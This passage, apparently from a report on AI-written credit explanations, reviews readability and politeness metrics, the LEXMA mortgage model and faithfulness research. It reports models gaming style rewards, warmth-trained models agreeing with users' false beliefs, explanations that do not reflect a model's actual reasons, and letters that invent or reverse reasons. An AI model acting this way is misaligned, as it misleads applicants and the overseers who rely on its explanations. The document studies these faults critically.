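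The formula doesn't take meaning into account. "Lien" counts as an easy word and "information" as a hard one, though more applicants know the second. It also gives an excellent score to this:

> We read your file. We thought hard about it. The answer is no.

The explanation has 13 words, 15 syllables and three sentences, which gives it a Flesch-Kincaid grade of −0.3. A child could read it, but it gives no reason for the refusal. A model trained only to lower the grade could learn to write this way.

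### Politeness and sentiment

Politeness density is the share of words that belong to politeness markers, such as "thank you", "please" and "appreciate". Suppose Dana's letter reads "Thank you for applying. Your debts would take too much income." Two of its 11 words belong to a marker, a density of 0.18. Adding another "Thank you" raises the density to 4 in 13, or 0.31, without making the letter noticeably kinder. The curt sentence "Please do not contact us again" has a density of 0.17, almost as high as the original letter's.

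Cheng and colleagues used the measure to train a model. To limit the benefit of repetition, they multiplied the density by four and capped the result at 1, so a model gains nothing from going above 0.25. Dana's original letter would score 0.73, and adding the second "Thank you" would raise the score to 1. A model could therefore still gain by adding a thank-you that the letter doesn't need.

Their results also show that the measure doesn't capture everything people find polite. The model's messages had the same average marker density, 0.223, before any training and after all of it, but people rated the later messages as more polite, at 4.59 out of 5 compared with 4.12. The raters must have noticed something other than the number of markers, perhaps clearer reasons or more useful advice.

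Lexicon sentiment uses lists of positive and negative words:

$$\frac{\text{positive} - \text{negative}}{\text{positive} + \text{negative}}$$

The result runs from −1, when every listed word in the text is negative, to +1, when every one is positive. General word lists are a poor fit for credit letters because they may count "risk" and "debt" as negative wherever they appear. The message "We have approved your loan. Your debt is low and we see little risk" is good news, but if "approved" is its only positive word, it scores (1 − 2) / (1 + 2) = −0.33. A refusal that reads "We appreciate your interest and wish you success" has two positive words and no negative ones, so it scores +1 even though it gives no reasons. A word list made for lending would fix the first problem but not the second, because the easiest way to avoid negative words in a refusal is to leave out the reasons.

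### What happens when a model is trained to be warm

A bank might go further and train its model to sound kind. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher studied the effects of this training in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025). They published an expanded version in *Nature* in April 2026 under the more cautious title *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*.

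Researchers asked GPT-4o to rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations to sound like a close and supportive friend while keeping all the facts. They then fine-tuned five models on the rewritten replies. To measure warmth, they used an older model, GPT-2, to calculate whether a text was more likely to follow phrases like "My friend said" or "The stranger said". Human raters confirmed that the fine-tuned models sounded warmer.

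The warm models gave more wrong answers on all four sets of test questions:

| Questions about | Increase in wrong answers |
|---|---|
| Medicine | 8.6 percentage points |
| Common misconceptions | 8.4 |
| Conspiracy theories | 5.4 |
| General knowledge | 4.9 |

The warm models' error rates were on average 7.4 percentage points higher than the original models', although the paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30. These are large increases, since the original models were wrong between 4 and 35 percent of the time. The gap grew to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness and to 11 when the user stated a false belief. In the paper's example, a user who is feeling down suggests that the Earth is flat, and the warm model sympathises and agrees.

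Ibrahim and colleagues checked several other explanations for the increase in errors. The training hadn't simply damaged the warm models, since they refused harmful requests about as often as the originals and did about as well on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, apart from the smallest model on one test. The warm models' replies were shorter, averaging 734 characters compared with 877, but the increase in errors was still 7 points after adjusting for length.

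As the strongest control, the researchers fine-tuned three of the models on a cold version of the same conversations, direct and without emotion. These models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the original models' to 13 points lower. According to the 2025 version, GPT-4o made the cold replies by removing the warmth from the warm ones. If the warm rewriting had introduced factual mistakes, many of them should have remained in the cold replies and made those models less accurate too. The researchers also tried instructing models to be warm instead of fine-tuning them, which raised errors by smaller and less consistent amounts.

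They don't claim that every way of making a model warm has this effect, and note that commercial developers may use methods that balance warmth and accuracy better. The models also had to answer questions from their own knowledge, whereas a bank's letter reports a decision the bank has already made. The danger is greater if the bank lets Dana discuss the refusal with a chatbot. If she writes that she is devastated and thinks the bank refused her because of her age, a warm model may be more likely to agree, even if age played no part.

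Having a model soften a finished letter is closer to what GPT-4o did when it rewrote the replies. The researchers checked the rewriting by comparing 50 of those replies with the originals, but didn't measure how often such rewriting introduces errors. Zytek found while developing Explingo that adding more style rules made errors more likely. A bank that adjusts a letter's tone last should check the letter's facts again afterwards.

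### Choosing a measure

| Question | Suitable measure |
|---|---|
| Are the figures in the letter right? | A program that compares them with the file |
| Does the letter match the attribution? | An accuracy check like Explingo's, tested on texts nobody used to tune it |
| Are the sentences too hard? | Flesch–Kincaid grade |
| Does the letter seem clear, fair and polite? | Ratings by people in the applicant's position |
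| Does the applicant know what to do next? | A test in which people say what they would change |
| Does the letter give the model's real reasons? | Changing the inputs, or a test of simulatability |

The formulas work best as warnings. If a letter scores 14 for readability, someone should look at it, but a score of 6 doesn't show that it's ready to send. The formulas also become less informative once a developer trains a model on them, because the model can get a better score without writing a better letter. A bank that trains a model on readability and politeness would need to judge the results by something else, such as whether people who read Dana's letter can say why the bank refused her and what would change its decision.

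## Can a model be trained to explain before it decides?

A bank can train a model to write its explanation before making a decision, instead of adding one afterward. Cheng and colleagues built such a system for US mortgages and first posted it in December 2025. The system, LEXMA ("LLM-based EXplanations for Multi-Audience decisions"), writes one kind of explanation for loan officers and another for applicants. Training made the model much better at predicting what lenders decided, and readers preferred its explanations, but it is still unknown whether those explanations give the model's real reasons.

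### Reasoning, explanation, decision

For each application $x$, the model writes a reasoning trace $c$, then an explanation $e$, then a decision $\hat{y}$:

$$c \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x) \qquad e \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x, c) \qquad \hat{y} \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x, c, e)$$

Here $\pi$ is the model, and the symbols after each bar represent the information available to it when it writes the part before the bar. For Dana, it would first write notes on her income and debts. It might then explain that debt payments would take 45 percent of her income and that her job is recent, and finally write "Denied".

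Cheng and colleagues expect that having the model explain before it decides will tie the explanation to the decision. They reward the model for correct decisions, which also makes it more likely to write the kind of explanations that came before them. The model should therefore learn to mention the factors that matter in its explanations without being given a list of them.

The prompt for applicants undermines this plan because it requires the model to summarise what went well if it is approving the loan and to list the main reasons if it is denying it. The model can follow that instruction only if it has decided before it starts the explanation. The decision is written last, but the model may have made it while writing the trace, or even earlier.

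### Learning from GPT-5's examples

LEXMA starts from Qwen3-4B, a small model with downloadable weights. In the first stage of training, Qwen learns to imitate explanations and decisions that GPT-5 wrote for 30,000 applications. The examples don't include GPT-5's reasoning traces, so this stage doesn't teach Qwen what to write in its own traces.

When GPT-5's decision differed from the lender's, Cheng and colleagues told it that the decision was wrong and asked it to work out why, then evaluate the application one more time. The new message had to read "as if this is the initial evaluation". They call this step reflection, and use it so that the examples include difficult applications as well as easy ones.

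But there are only two possible decisions, so telling GPT-5 that "approve" is wrong also tells it that the answer is "deny". Its second message is then a post-hoc explanation of that answer, and Qwen learns to write that kind of text before deciding. This may have happened often, since GPT-5 got about a third of the test applications wrong.

Training a model to explain before it decides may also make it less accurate. In *Rethinking Synthetic Rationale Supervision for Disease Prediction* (2026), one model wrote explanations for patients' records after seeing the correct diagnosis, and other models were then trained on those explanations. Across 504 configurations, models trained to write the explanation first predicted disease substantially worse than models trained to give only the diagnosis. Putting the diagnosis before the same explanations restored their performance. The first stage of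 LEXMA made Qwen more accurate, but Cheng and colleagues didn't compare it with a version that decides first, so we don't know whether the order helped or hurt.

### Learning by comparing attempts

The second stage uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that DeepSeek developed. The model makes several complete attempts at the same application, each with its own trace, explanation and decision. An attempt earns a reward of 1 if its decision matches the lender's and 0 if it doesn't. Its advantage is its reward minus the average for the group:

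$$\hat{A}_j = r_j - \bar{r}$$

Suppose the model makes four attempts at Dana's application, which the bank refused.

| Explanation | Decision | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt payments at 45% of income, recent job | Deny | 1 | +0.25 |
| No missed payments, debts only a little over the guideline | Approve | 0 | −0.75 |
| Debt payments at 45% of income | Deny | 1 | +0.25 |
| Several missed payments | Deny | 1 | +0.25 |

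The average reward is 0.75, so the three refusals have an advantage of 0.25 each and the approval has one of −0.75. Training makes those three attempts more likely and the approval less likely. If all four had refused, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from Dana's file.

The full objective limits how far the model can move in one update:

$$J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G}\min\big(\rho_j \hat{A}_j,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_j, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_j\big)\Big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{old}})$$

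$G$ is the number of attempts, and $\rho_j$ is the probability of an attempt under the updated model divided by its probability before the update. If $\epsilon$ were 0.2, raising a good attempt's probability would increase the objective only up to a 20 percent rise. The last term penalises the updated model, $\pi_\theta$, for drifting from the old one, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty.

The fourth explanation in the table is false, because Dana has never missed a payment, but it gets the same advantage as the accurate ones. *A Brief Overview* (2026), a survey of training methods, describes this as a general weakness of GRPO, because the whole sequence gets a single reward and it's hard to tell which words deserved it. Over many applications, false claims about missed payments should lead to wrong decisions more often than true ones do, which would discourage them, but only if the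 decision depends on what the explanation claims.

### A separate adapter for tone

LEXMA has two adapters, which are small sets of extra parameters that training can change while the original model stays fixed. The correctness adapter is trained with rewards for matching lenders' decisions. During this stage, the prompts alternate between the officer's version and the applicant's so that the decision won't depend on who will read the explanation.

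The tone adapter is trained afterwards, only on messages to applicants, while the correctness adapter stays switched on but no longer changes. After training, officers get explanations from the correctness adapter alone, and applicants get them from both adapters together.

The tone reward adds one point for a Flesch–Kincaid grade of 8 or lower to the capped politeness score:

$$r = \mathbf{1}[\text{grade} \le 8] + \min(1, 4d)$$

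where $d$ is the density of politeness markers. A letter at grade 7 with a density of 0.20 earns 1 + 0.8 = 1.8. A letter at grade 9 with a density of 0.25 earns 0 + 1 = 1, so the model learns to prefer the first.

Neither part of this reward depends on whether the decision is right or the reasons are true. *Self-Rewarded Reinforcement Learning for Better-Structured Medical Explanations in Small Language Models* (2026) acknowledges the same gap in a system that rewards the style of medical explanations, where a long, varied and medically wrong explanation could score well. A small check found no such case, probably because the original model already knew enough medicine. LEXMA relies on the frozen correctness adapter to keep the decisions right.

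### How well LEXMA predicts lenders' decisions

The applications come from the 2024 records that US lenders file under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act. Cheng and colleagues kept only applications that ended in approval or denial and removed facts that exist only after the decision, such as total loan costs. This left 41 inputs per application, which a program turned into a short description. Lenders had approved about 75 percent of the applications, but the researchers trained the model on equal numbers of approvals and denials. The correctness stage used 15,000 applications and took about 30 hours on two graphics processors. The tone stage used 1,000 and took about two hours.

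A decision counts as "correct" here if it matches the lender's, whether or not the lender's decision was fair or wise. The table compares LEXMA with the untrained model, GPT-5 and XGBoost, a program based on decision trees. F1 combines precision (the share of the model's approvals that lenders also approved) with recall (the share of lenders' approvals that the model also approved).

| | F1, officer prompt | F1, applicant prompt | Accuracy, officer prompt | Accuracy, applicant prompt |
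|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained Qwen3-4B | 0.723 | 0.726 | 62.7% | 63.2% |
| GPT-5 | 0.730 | 0.771 | 63.9% | 67.9% |
| Qwen after GPT-5's examples | 0.825 | 0.793 | 75.7% | 71.7% |
| LEXMA | 0.897 | 0.893 | 84.5% | 82.5% |
| XGBoost | 0.917 | 0.917 | 87.5% | 87.5% |

F1 tends to be high when most applications are approved. A program that approved everyone would have a precision of 0.75 and a recall of 1, for an F1 of 0.857, which is higher than GPT-5's and not far below LEXMA's. Accuracy separates them better, since the program would be right only 75 percent of the time. GPT-5 also had no training on lenders' decisions, so comparing it with LEXMA mainly shows how much that training helps. A bank that replaced XGBoost with LEXMA would lose 3 to 5 points of accuracy but gain written explanations.

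### What readers made of the explanations

Three loan professionals, each with at least 14 years of experience, compared LEXMA's explanations with the untrained model's on ten applications apiece. They preferred LEXMA's in 24 of 30 comparisons. The largest gain in their ratings, from 2.2 to 3.9 out of 5, was on whether the decision suited the application, so some of their preference probably reflects better decisions rather than better explanations.

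People recruited online to imagine being the applicant preferred LEXMA's message in 418 of 536 comparisons, or 78 percent. Average satisfaction rose from 3.7 to 4.4, and the rating for concrete, doable next steps rose from 3.4 to 4.1.

Training for correctness alone had made the messages worse for applicants. The average reading grade rose from 6.9 to 9.4, and politeness density fell from 0.22 to 0.17. Tone training then lowered the reading grade to 6.0 and returned politeness to its starting level. But readers compared only the untrained model with the finished one, so we can't tell from their ratings how much of the improvement came from tone training.

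The paper's main example is a homeowner in Ohio who wanted to refinance a house worth $255,000 with a loan of $205,000. The applicant earned $42,000 a year, and the file didn't include a debt-to-income ratio. The untrained model overlooked the missing ratio and approved the loan. The trained model refused it, as the lender had. It explained that an income at this level couldn't support the loan without verified offsets.

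Cheng and colleagues present this as a shift to explanations based on the evidence in the file. The explanation is certainly more relevant, but the file doesn't show whether it gives the actual reason for the refusal. At an assumed interest rate of 7 percent over 30 years, the payments would be about $1,364 a month, or 39 percent of the applicant's income before tax. That leaves little room for property taxes or other debts, but the loan isn't obviously unaffordable. The lender and the model may each have refused it for some other reason. Doubling the income in the file and running the model again could help show whether income affected the model's decision.

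### Did tone training change the decisions?

Cheng and colleagues conclude that the tone stage changed the style of the explanations "without materially altering the decisions", but on the applicant prompt the model approved many more people after it. Precision fell from 0.898 to 0.830, while recall rose from 0.889 to 0.967. These changes cancel out in F1, which stayed at 0.893, and accuracy fell only from 84.0 to 82.5 percent.

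The counts in the table below are calculated from the paper's precision and recall, and don't appear in the paper. They assume 1,000 applications, of which lenders approved 750 and refused 250.

| | Applicant prompt, before | Applicant prompt, after | Officer prompt, before | Officer prompt, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approvals that match the lender's (recall × 750) | 666.8 | 725.3 | 667.5 | 677.3 |
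| All approvals (row above ÷ precision) | 742.5 | 873.8 | 739.2 | 752.5 |
| Wrong approvals (the difference) | 75.7 | 148.5 | 71.7 | 75.2 |
| Share of the 250 refused applications | 30% | 59% | 29% | 30% |

On the applicant prompt, the model approved 59 percent of the applications that lenders had refused, up from 30 percent. By the same calculation, XGBoost approved 23 percent. The model also turned away fewer people whom lenders had accepted, about 25 instead of 83. If lenders had actually approved 74 or 76 percent of the test applications, these percentages would change by about three points at most, and the rate of wrong approvals would still nearly double.

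The tone adapter made the model lenient when the prompt asked for a friendly note to the applicant, which is the only prompt the adapter was trained on. No such shift appears on the officer prompt, so the adapter didn't make the model lenient in general.

Some possible causes lie in the design. The correctness adapter is frozen, but the tone adapter still changes the model that writes the decision. The decision also follows the explanation, so a model that has just written something warm and encouraging may be more likely to approve. Good news may also be easier to write politely and in short sentences, in which case an attempt that wrongly approves an application would tend to earn a higher tone reward than one that correctly refuses it. Cheng and colleagues don't test any of these.

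The result matters to a bank because the finished system uses one version for officers and another for applicants. The officers' version approves about 739 of 1,000 applications and the applicants' version about 874, so they must disagree on at least 135. Dana could get an approval letter for a mortgage that the officers' version refused. The bank could prevent this by fixing the decision first and then having the tone adapter write a letter for it. The letter would be an ordinary post-hoc explanation, but it would match the decision.

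### Does rewarding correct decisions make explanations faithful?

*LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* separates three claims that people often make together: that a model predicts a decision, that it gives an intelligible reason for it, and that the reason reflects why the decision occurred. There is good evidence for the first two claims about LEXMA. The third requires evidence that the explanation is connected to whatever produced the decision, and neither accuracy nor readers' ratings can provide it.

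The reward doesn't supply it either. The model still has the whole application and its own trace when it decides, so it can be right without using the explanation. The applications also contain facts that a bank would rather not mention. Cheng and colleagues removed race, ethnicity and sex, but the description of the Ohio application includes the share of minority residents in the neighbourhood. If that figure helps to predict what lenders did, a reward for matching lenders will encourage the model to use it, and nothing in the training encourages the model to disclose that use.

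Experiments on other tasks suggest that rewarding correct answers can even weaken the link between what a model writes and what it decides. In *RFEval*, Han, Lee and Do (2026) put flawed reasoning at the start of a model's trace and let the model continue. They counted the result as faithful if the flawed reasoning had an effect and the text was coherent from the trace through to the answer. A model could reject the flawed reasoning and still pass if it did so explicitly.

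They compared versions of two small models, MiMo-7B and Olmo-3-7B, that had learned from examples, as Qwen had from GPT-5's. Adding reinforcement learning with rewards for correct answers lowered MiMo's faithfulness from 60 to 46 percent and Olmo's from 61 to 51 percent. Many failures in the study were "silent corrections", where a model accepted the flaw in its text and then gave an answer that didn't follow from it. In a loan decision, a silent correction could keep a mistake in the explanation from affecting Dana's result, but the explanation she received would contradict the decision.

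*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) also finds that rewards for correct answers aren't enough, but its results are more encouraging for LEXMA's sequence of stages. Reinforcement learning after supervised learning made the trace matter more to the answer and helped another reader reach the same answer from the trace. The two studies measure different things, and neither involves loans, so it's hard to predict which result would hold for LEXMA.

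### The missing test

Cheng and colleagues never changed an explanation to see whether the decision followed. For Dana, the test could work like this:

1. Run the model on her application and stop it just before the decision.
2. Change "45 percent of income" in the explanation to "34 percent", and leave the application and the trace alone. Remove any wording that gives away the decision, since the model could simply copy it.
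3. Let the model write its decision.
4. Do the same with a version that rewords the explanation but keeps its meaning.

If changing the figure turns many refusals into approvals and rewording the explanation doesn't, the decision depends on the explanation's content. If the model still refuses, it may be relying on the 45 percent figure that remains in its trace. A second round of the test would have to change the trace too.

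In *Breaking the Chain*, Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models this way, including an untuned version of the model behind LEXMA. In one task, a model graded a student's chemistry answer by marking items on a checklist as true or false, then giving a score. The researchers changed some of the items and checked whether the score changed to match. Qwen3-4B's original score agreed with its checklist 92 percent of the time, but its scores agreed both before and after the change only 68 percent of the time. Across all 12 models, the average drop was about 18 to 23 percentage points on three of the four tasks.

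Part of the problem was arithmetic. Most of the gap disappeared when models could pass the checklist to a program that worked out the result. A bank could likewise have the model fill in a checklist about Dana and let an ordinary program apply the bank's rules. The decision would then follow from the checklist, though the model could still fill it in wrongly.

Greater accuracy didn't reliably make models more consistent with their explanations. Somov and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to follow edited checklists, and the training worked well for grading. On a fact-checking task, the same training raised the model's accuracy from 63 to 92 percent, but the share of cases in which it stayed consistent before and after an edit fell from 31 to 29 percent. Models also tended to follow edits that introduced a mistake more often than edits that corrected one. A loan officer who learned that Dana's bonus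 was monthly and corrected the explanation might find that the model still refused Dana the loan.

A model could pass the test and still give Dana an explanation that leaves out a cause of its decision. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, Siegel and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes causal faithfulness, where the decision depends on the explanation, from explanatory faithfulness, where the explanation reflects how the model decided. Suppose Dana's postcode leads the model to write a harsh explanation about her debts, which then leads it to refuse her application. The decision depends on the explanation, but the explanation leaves out the postcode. To discover the postcode's influence, someone has to change it in her application and run the model again.

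### Rewarding the right reasons

Cheah and colleagues built that kind of change into the training. They add a factor to a question, such as a teacher's opinion about the answer, and record whether the model's decision changes. The model then explains its decision. It earns a reward of 1 if the explanation mentions a factor that changed the decision or leaves out one that didn't, and 0 otherwise. For example, if a new postcode turned Dana's approval into a refusal, the model would have to mention the postcode to earn the reward, but if the decision stayed the same, it would have to leave the postcode out.

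The method uses GRPO, like LEXMA, but the model decides first and explains afterwards. The researchers measured the correlation between whether a factor changed the decision and whether the explanation mentioned it. A model that mentions everything or nothing scores zero. For opinions, the correlation rose from near zero to 0.66 in Llama3.1-8B and 0.61 in Qwen3-8B. The paper gives identical figures for a separate test, in which the models only predicted whether a factor had changed their decision, so one pair of figures may be a mistake.

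Before training, the researchers recorded which factors mattered to the model's decisions, but they didn't check again as the model changed. Some of the improvement may therefore come from its decisions shifting to match the old records. The explanations also got shorter, which could remove context that a reader needs. The skill didn't transfer well either. After training on random inserted words, Llama scored only 0.18 on opinions and Qwen showed no comparable improvement. A bank would probably have to train its model on postcodes if it wanted the explanations to disclose when postcodes affected a decision.

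Rewards for faithfulness can also fail. *Why2Speak* (2026) reports that rewarding a model for answers that changed when someone disturbed its reasoning brought no measurable improvement over rewarding accuracy alone. This is probably because a model can earn the reward by depending on the presence of some reasoning, whatever it contains. Results also varied more between repeated training runs than between rewards, which is a reason not to draw strong conclusions from a single version of LEXMA.

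Another option is to reward simulatability, as *Self-CTRL* (2026) does. This is closer to what Dana needs, because an explanation that let her predict how the model would respond to a smaller car loan would help her plan. But *Would this change your answer?* (2026) found that training models to explain unusual behaviour and mistakes didn't consistently help observers predict it. These explanations helped weaker observers but misled stronger ones, because they made confident, specific claims about what would change the model's behaviour, and those claims were often wrong. Such an explanation might wrongly state that paying off €200 a month of debt would get Dana the mortgage.

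Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*, reward explanations for helping people decide correctly. Volunteers had to tell human writing from AI writing, with a few hints from a model about what to look for. The researchers collected 21,263 decisions from 2,452 volunteers and trained a small program to predict how people would respond to a given text and its hints. A language model then received more reward when the program predicted a higher chance that a person would answer correctly.

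One of the three methods compared with the new one has much the same design as LEXMA's correctness stage. The model writes an explanation, then its decision, and earns a reward if the decision is right. In an experiment with 693 people, those who read explanations from the new method were right an estimated 63.7 percent of the time, compared with at most 55.1 percent for any of the three alternatives and 50 percent for guessing. So rewarding a model for reaching a correct decision after explaining did little to help people decide correctly, at least on this task.

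Shu and colleagues could tell people's good decisions from bad ones because they knew who or what had written each text. To train explanations for its loan officers in the same way, a bank would need to know which applicants could have repaid, and it rarely finds that out about the people it refuses.

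## What goes wrong when a language model explains another model's decision?

LEXMA uses one model to decide and explain, but a lender that scores applicants with decision trees needs a separate language model to write its letters. The language model took no part in the decision, so it has to get the reasons from a feature attribution, and it can misreport them. But a checker can compare each sentence with the attribution, a fixed reference that the lender doesn't have when a model explains itself.

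### From a score to a letter

At Dana's second bank, the process would run like this:

1. A decision-tree model scores her file at 37 out of 100. She needs 50.
2. SHAP gives the contributions described earlier: −30 for her debts, −8 for her short time in the job and +5 for her clean payment record.
3. A program ranks these factors by size, whatever their sign, and keeps the largest few.
4. The program puts them into a prompt, along with Dana's file and some figures on accepted applicants for comparison.
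5. A language model writes the letter.

*Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens, 2026) includes a prompt of this kind. The prompt explains what a SHAP value is, lists the top three factors and asks for at most 250 words. The letter has to give the predicted probability, describe how each factor contributed and advise the person on what to do next, without quoting any SHAP values. So the language model must turn "−30" into words such as "the main reason". It also needs Dana's file, because −30 doesn't show how high her debts are.

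### Values, signs and ranks

Suppose the language model writes this to Dana:

> The main reason for our decision is that your debt payments take 54% of your income. Your record of no missed payments also counted against you. So did your 14 months in your job, though this mattered least.

A checker can compare the letter with the attribution in three ways. Value accuracy is the share of figures that are correct. Sign accuracy is the share of factors given the correct direction, and rank accuracy is the share placed in the correct order of importance.

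| Factor | Attribution and file | Letter | Value | Sign | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debt payments | 45%, lowers score, 1st | 54%, lowers score, 1st | Wrong | Right | Right |
| Time in job | 14 months, lowers score, 2nd | 14 months, lowers score, 3rd | Right | Right | Wrong |
| Missed payments | None, raises score, 3rd | None, lowers score, 2nd | Right | Wrong | Wrong |

The letter scores 2/3 for values, 2/3 for signs and 1/3 for ranks. Rank accuracy tends to look worse than the other two because swapping two factors counts as two mistakes.

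Dana knows what she owes, so she could spot the wrong percentage herself. But she can't tell that her payment record raised her score. She might assume the bank has a late payment on file and spend weeks disputing a correct record.

Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens (2024), in *How good is my story?*, proposed these measures. For a letter about $n$ factors, each one is

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{\text{claims that match}}{n - \text{claims the letter doesn't make}}$$

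If the letter had mentioned "high debt payments" without a figure, its value accuracy would be 2/2. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (He and Martens, 2026) goes further and counts a missing figure as correct. Under either rule, a letter that leaves out figures can score higher than one that includes them.

A language model extracts the claims from the letter, and an ordinary program compares them with the attribution. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues tested this method on 60 letters written from scrambled attributions, and it flagged all of them. It also flagged eight of 60 letters written by the research team, and seven of those eight contained real mistakes or unclear wording.

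All these papers call the measures "faithfulness", although, like Explingo's accuracy mark, they only compare the text with the attribution.

### Plausible falsehoods

Van den Bulck and colleagues used four public datasets: loan applications from 1970s Germany, a survey of employees in Saudi companies, records of Portuguese school students, and records of law students. On each, they trained a random forest, which combines many decision trees, and picked 100 people for whom it predicted a bad outcome. They treated the prediction as a decision against the person, such as a refused loan or promotion, and had five language models write to each person about it.

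| Model | Values right | Signs right | Ranks right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9% | 98.6% | 92.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8% | 94.4% | 90.6% |
| Mistral Large | 95.0% | 89.7% | 80.5% |
| Ministral 14B | 92.9% | 76.2% | 72.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 95.5% | 71.2% | 72.5% |

All five models copied figures fairly well, but the two small ones got about a quarter of the directions wrong. On the loan applications, GPT-4o-mini got only 60.5 percent of the directions right.

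When a letter got the direction of a factor's effect wrong, 86 percent of the time it presented a factor that had helped the person as a reason for the decision against them. Van den Bulck and colleagues use the term "plausible falsehood" for a statement that sounds reasonable but contradicts the attribution. The small models described more than half of all helpful factors this way, compared with 3 percent for Claude. In the German data, having no checking account counted in an applicant's favour, as did a credit history labelled "critical". GPT-4o-mini never described such values correctly, while Claude and GPT-4.1 did so at least 80 percent of the time.

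Suppose the second bank's model had learned that people in their second year in a job repay unusually well, so Dana's 14 months raised her score. A letter that gave her short time in the job as the reason for her rejection would still sound right to her and the loan officer. She might wait three years before applying again and lose the advantage her 14 months had given her.

An earlier experiment suggests why language models do this. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues reversed the sign of every factor before giving the attribution to four models. The models' explanations matched the original signs 15 to 31 percent of the time, compared with about 4 percent if they had simply reported what they were given. The models were therefore changing claims that seemed absurd, such as that scoring five goals hurts a football team's chances of an award. These changes happened to restore the truth, but nothing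 the models were given showed that the signs had been reversed. The same tendency makes an explanation false when a real attribution is surprising.

The habit also appears when a language model makes the prediction itself. *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (2025) used financial data to compare models' statements about which factors helped or hurt with SHAP values for the models' own predictions. Gemma-2-9B's statements agreed with its SHAP values 50 percent of the time, or 57 percent when it also had to give reasons. The paper suggests that the models relied on what the factors' names usually imply.

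### When nothing counted against the person

In a third of the student cases, all three factors in the prompt had pushed towards passing, yet the decision went against the student. This can happen because smaller factors outweigh the top three, or because SHAP compares a person with the average prediction rather than with the cut-off. If the second bank required a score of at least 80, it would refuse an applicant whose contributions of +3, +1 and +1 raised their score from the average of 70 to 75, although every factor had helped. The cut-off for the students was strict, since a predicted 10 percent chance of failing was enough to send them to remedial classes.

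A correct letter would have to state that the main factors were all in the student's favour. Ministral and Mistral Large often made up a problem instead. One letter to students who had never failed a class included the line "your record shows you've faced challenges in the past".

For the Saudi employees, GPT-4o-mini sometimes replaced an employee's details with the most common values among accepted employees and based its explanation on those. It told employees who had received job offers from other companies that they "have had limited external offers", which might suggest a lack of confidence.

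### How errors fall on different groups

None of the random forests used protected attributes, which are characteristics such as sex, race and age that discrimination law covers. The language model could still treat groups differently, so Van den Bulck and colleagues generated letters under three conditions:

- the prompt included the person's real protected attributes
- the prompt left them out
- the prompt gave a false value for one of them, such as "male" for a woman, and kept everything else the same

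Changing "female" to "male" in the prompt shows whether the label itself affects the letter. If letters to women are worse even when the prompt leaves out their sex, something else in their files must be the cause.

The clearest example involves work experience. In the Saudi data, having one to five years of experience favoured the employee every time it was among the top factors. GPT-4o-mini reversed this in 37 of 39 cases, on the grounds that greater experience "correlates with stability and commitment". The error affected women more, although it had nothing to do with sex, because 53 percent of the women had one to five years of experience, compared with 26 percent of the men. As a result, GPT-4o-mini gave the right direction for the most important factor in 37 percent of letters to women and 70 percent of letters to men.

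Younger employees fared even worse, at 34 percent, compared with 67 percent for older ones. Relabelling the younger employees as older left their figure almost unchanged, at 32 percent, so the error came from their experience. A bank that tested its letters only by swapping "female" for "male" would have missed it.

### What changes when the model knows who the reader is

Claude made almost no mistakes about directions, but it reacted to the labels. In 38 percent of its letters to rejected non-white law school applicants, it added a disclaimer that gender and race had played no role, compared with 12 percent of its letters to rejected white applicants. When the researchers relabelled the non-white applicants as white, the figure fell to 10 percent.

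The disclaimer is true, but it uses up some of the 250 words. Letters with a disclaimer mentioned 10.7 percent of the factors outside the top three, compared with 23.6 percent for letters without one. Letters for non-white applicants mentioned 14.7 percent of those factors when the prompt included race and 28.0 percent when it didn't. The law data has only three such factors, so this is a drop from about 0.8 per letter to 0.4. An individual applicant would barely notice the loss, but it falls mainly on the people the disclaimer is meant to reassure.

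GPT-4o-mini mentioned health in 28 percent of letters to students in poor health and 2 percent of letters to other students. In nearly half of these mentions, it claimed that health had affected the outcome, although the prompt stated that the decision model hadn't used health.

The labels also changed the letters' tone, measured from −1 to 1 using the positive and negative word counts described earlier. GPT-4.1's letters averaged 0.44 for girls and 0.37 for boys. Letters for girls relabelled as boys averaged 0.36, and the gap disappeared when the prompt didn't state the person's sex. The score for GPT-4o-mini's letters to credit applicants aged 30 or over fell from 0.04 to −0.03 when the prompt gave their age as 25. Ministral wrote more negatively about women's credit files even when the prompt labelled them as men's, and most of that gap remains unexplained.

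These differences are small. In a letter with 20 words from the word lists, replacing one positive word with a negative one moves the score by 0.1, and nobody has tested whether readers notice the change. The lists were also designed for product reviews.

In all, Van den Bulck and colleagues report 59 significant differences: 19 in accuracy, 34 in what the letters mention and 6 in tone. Some of these overlap, since a single disclaimer can count as a mention of gender, a mention of race and a larger share of protected attributes. The researchers corrected for the number of tests separately within small batches, and their design implies there were hundreds of batches, so some of the 59 differences are probably due to chance. The work-experience and health results are more reliable because the researchers could find the faulty sentences in the letters.

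Some differences are also harmless. Letters mentioned good university grades more often than poor ones, and women in the law data had good grades more often than men, so it isn't discrimination to tell a woman about this real strength in her file.

### Which remedy works for which fault

| Difference between groups | Main cause | What helped | What didn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong values, signs and ranks | Details that one group has more often | A more accurate language model | Leaving out protected attributes |
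| Disclaimers and claims about health | The label in the prompt | Leaving out protected attributes | A more accurate language model |
| Tone | Mostly the label | Leaving out protected attributes, in most cases | A more accurate language model |

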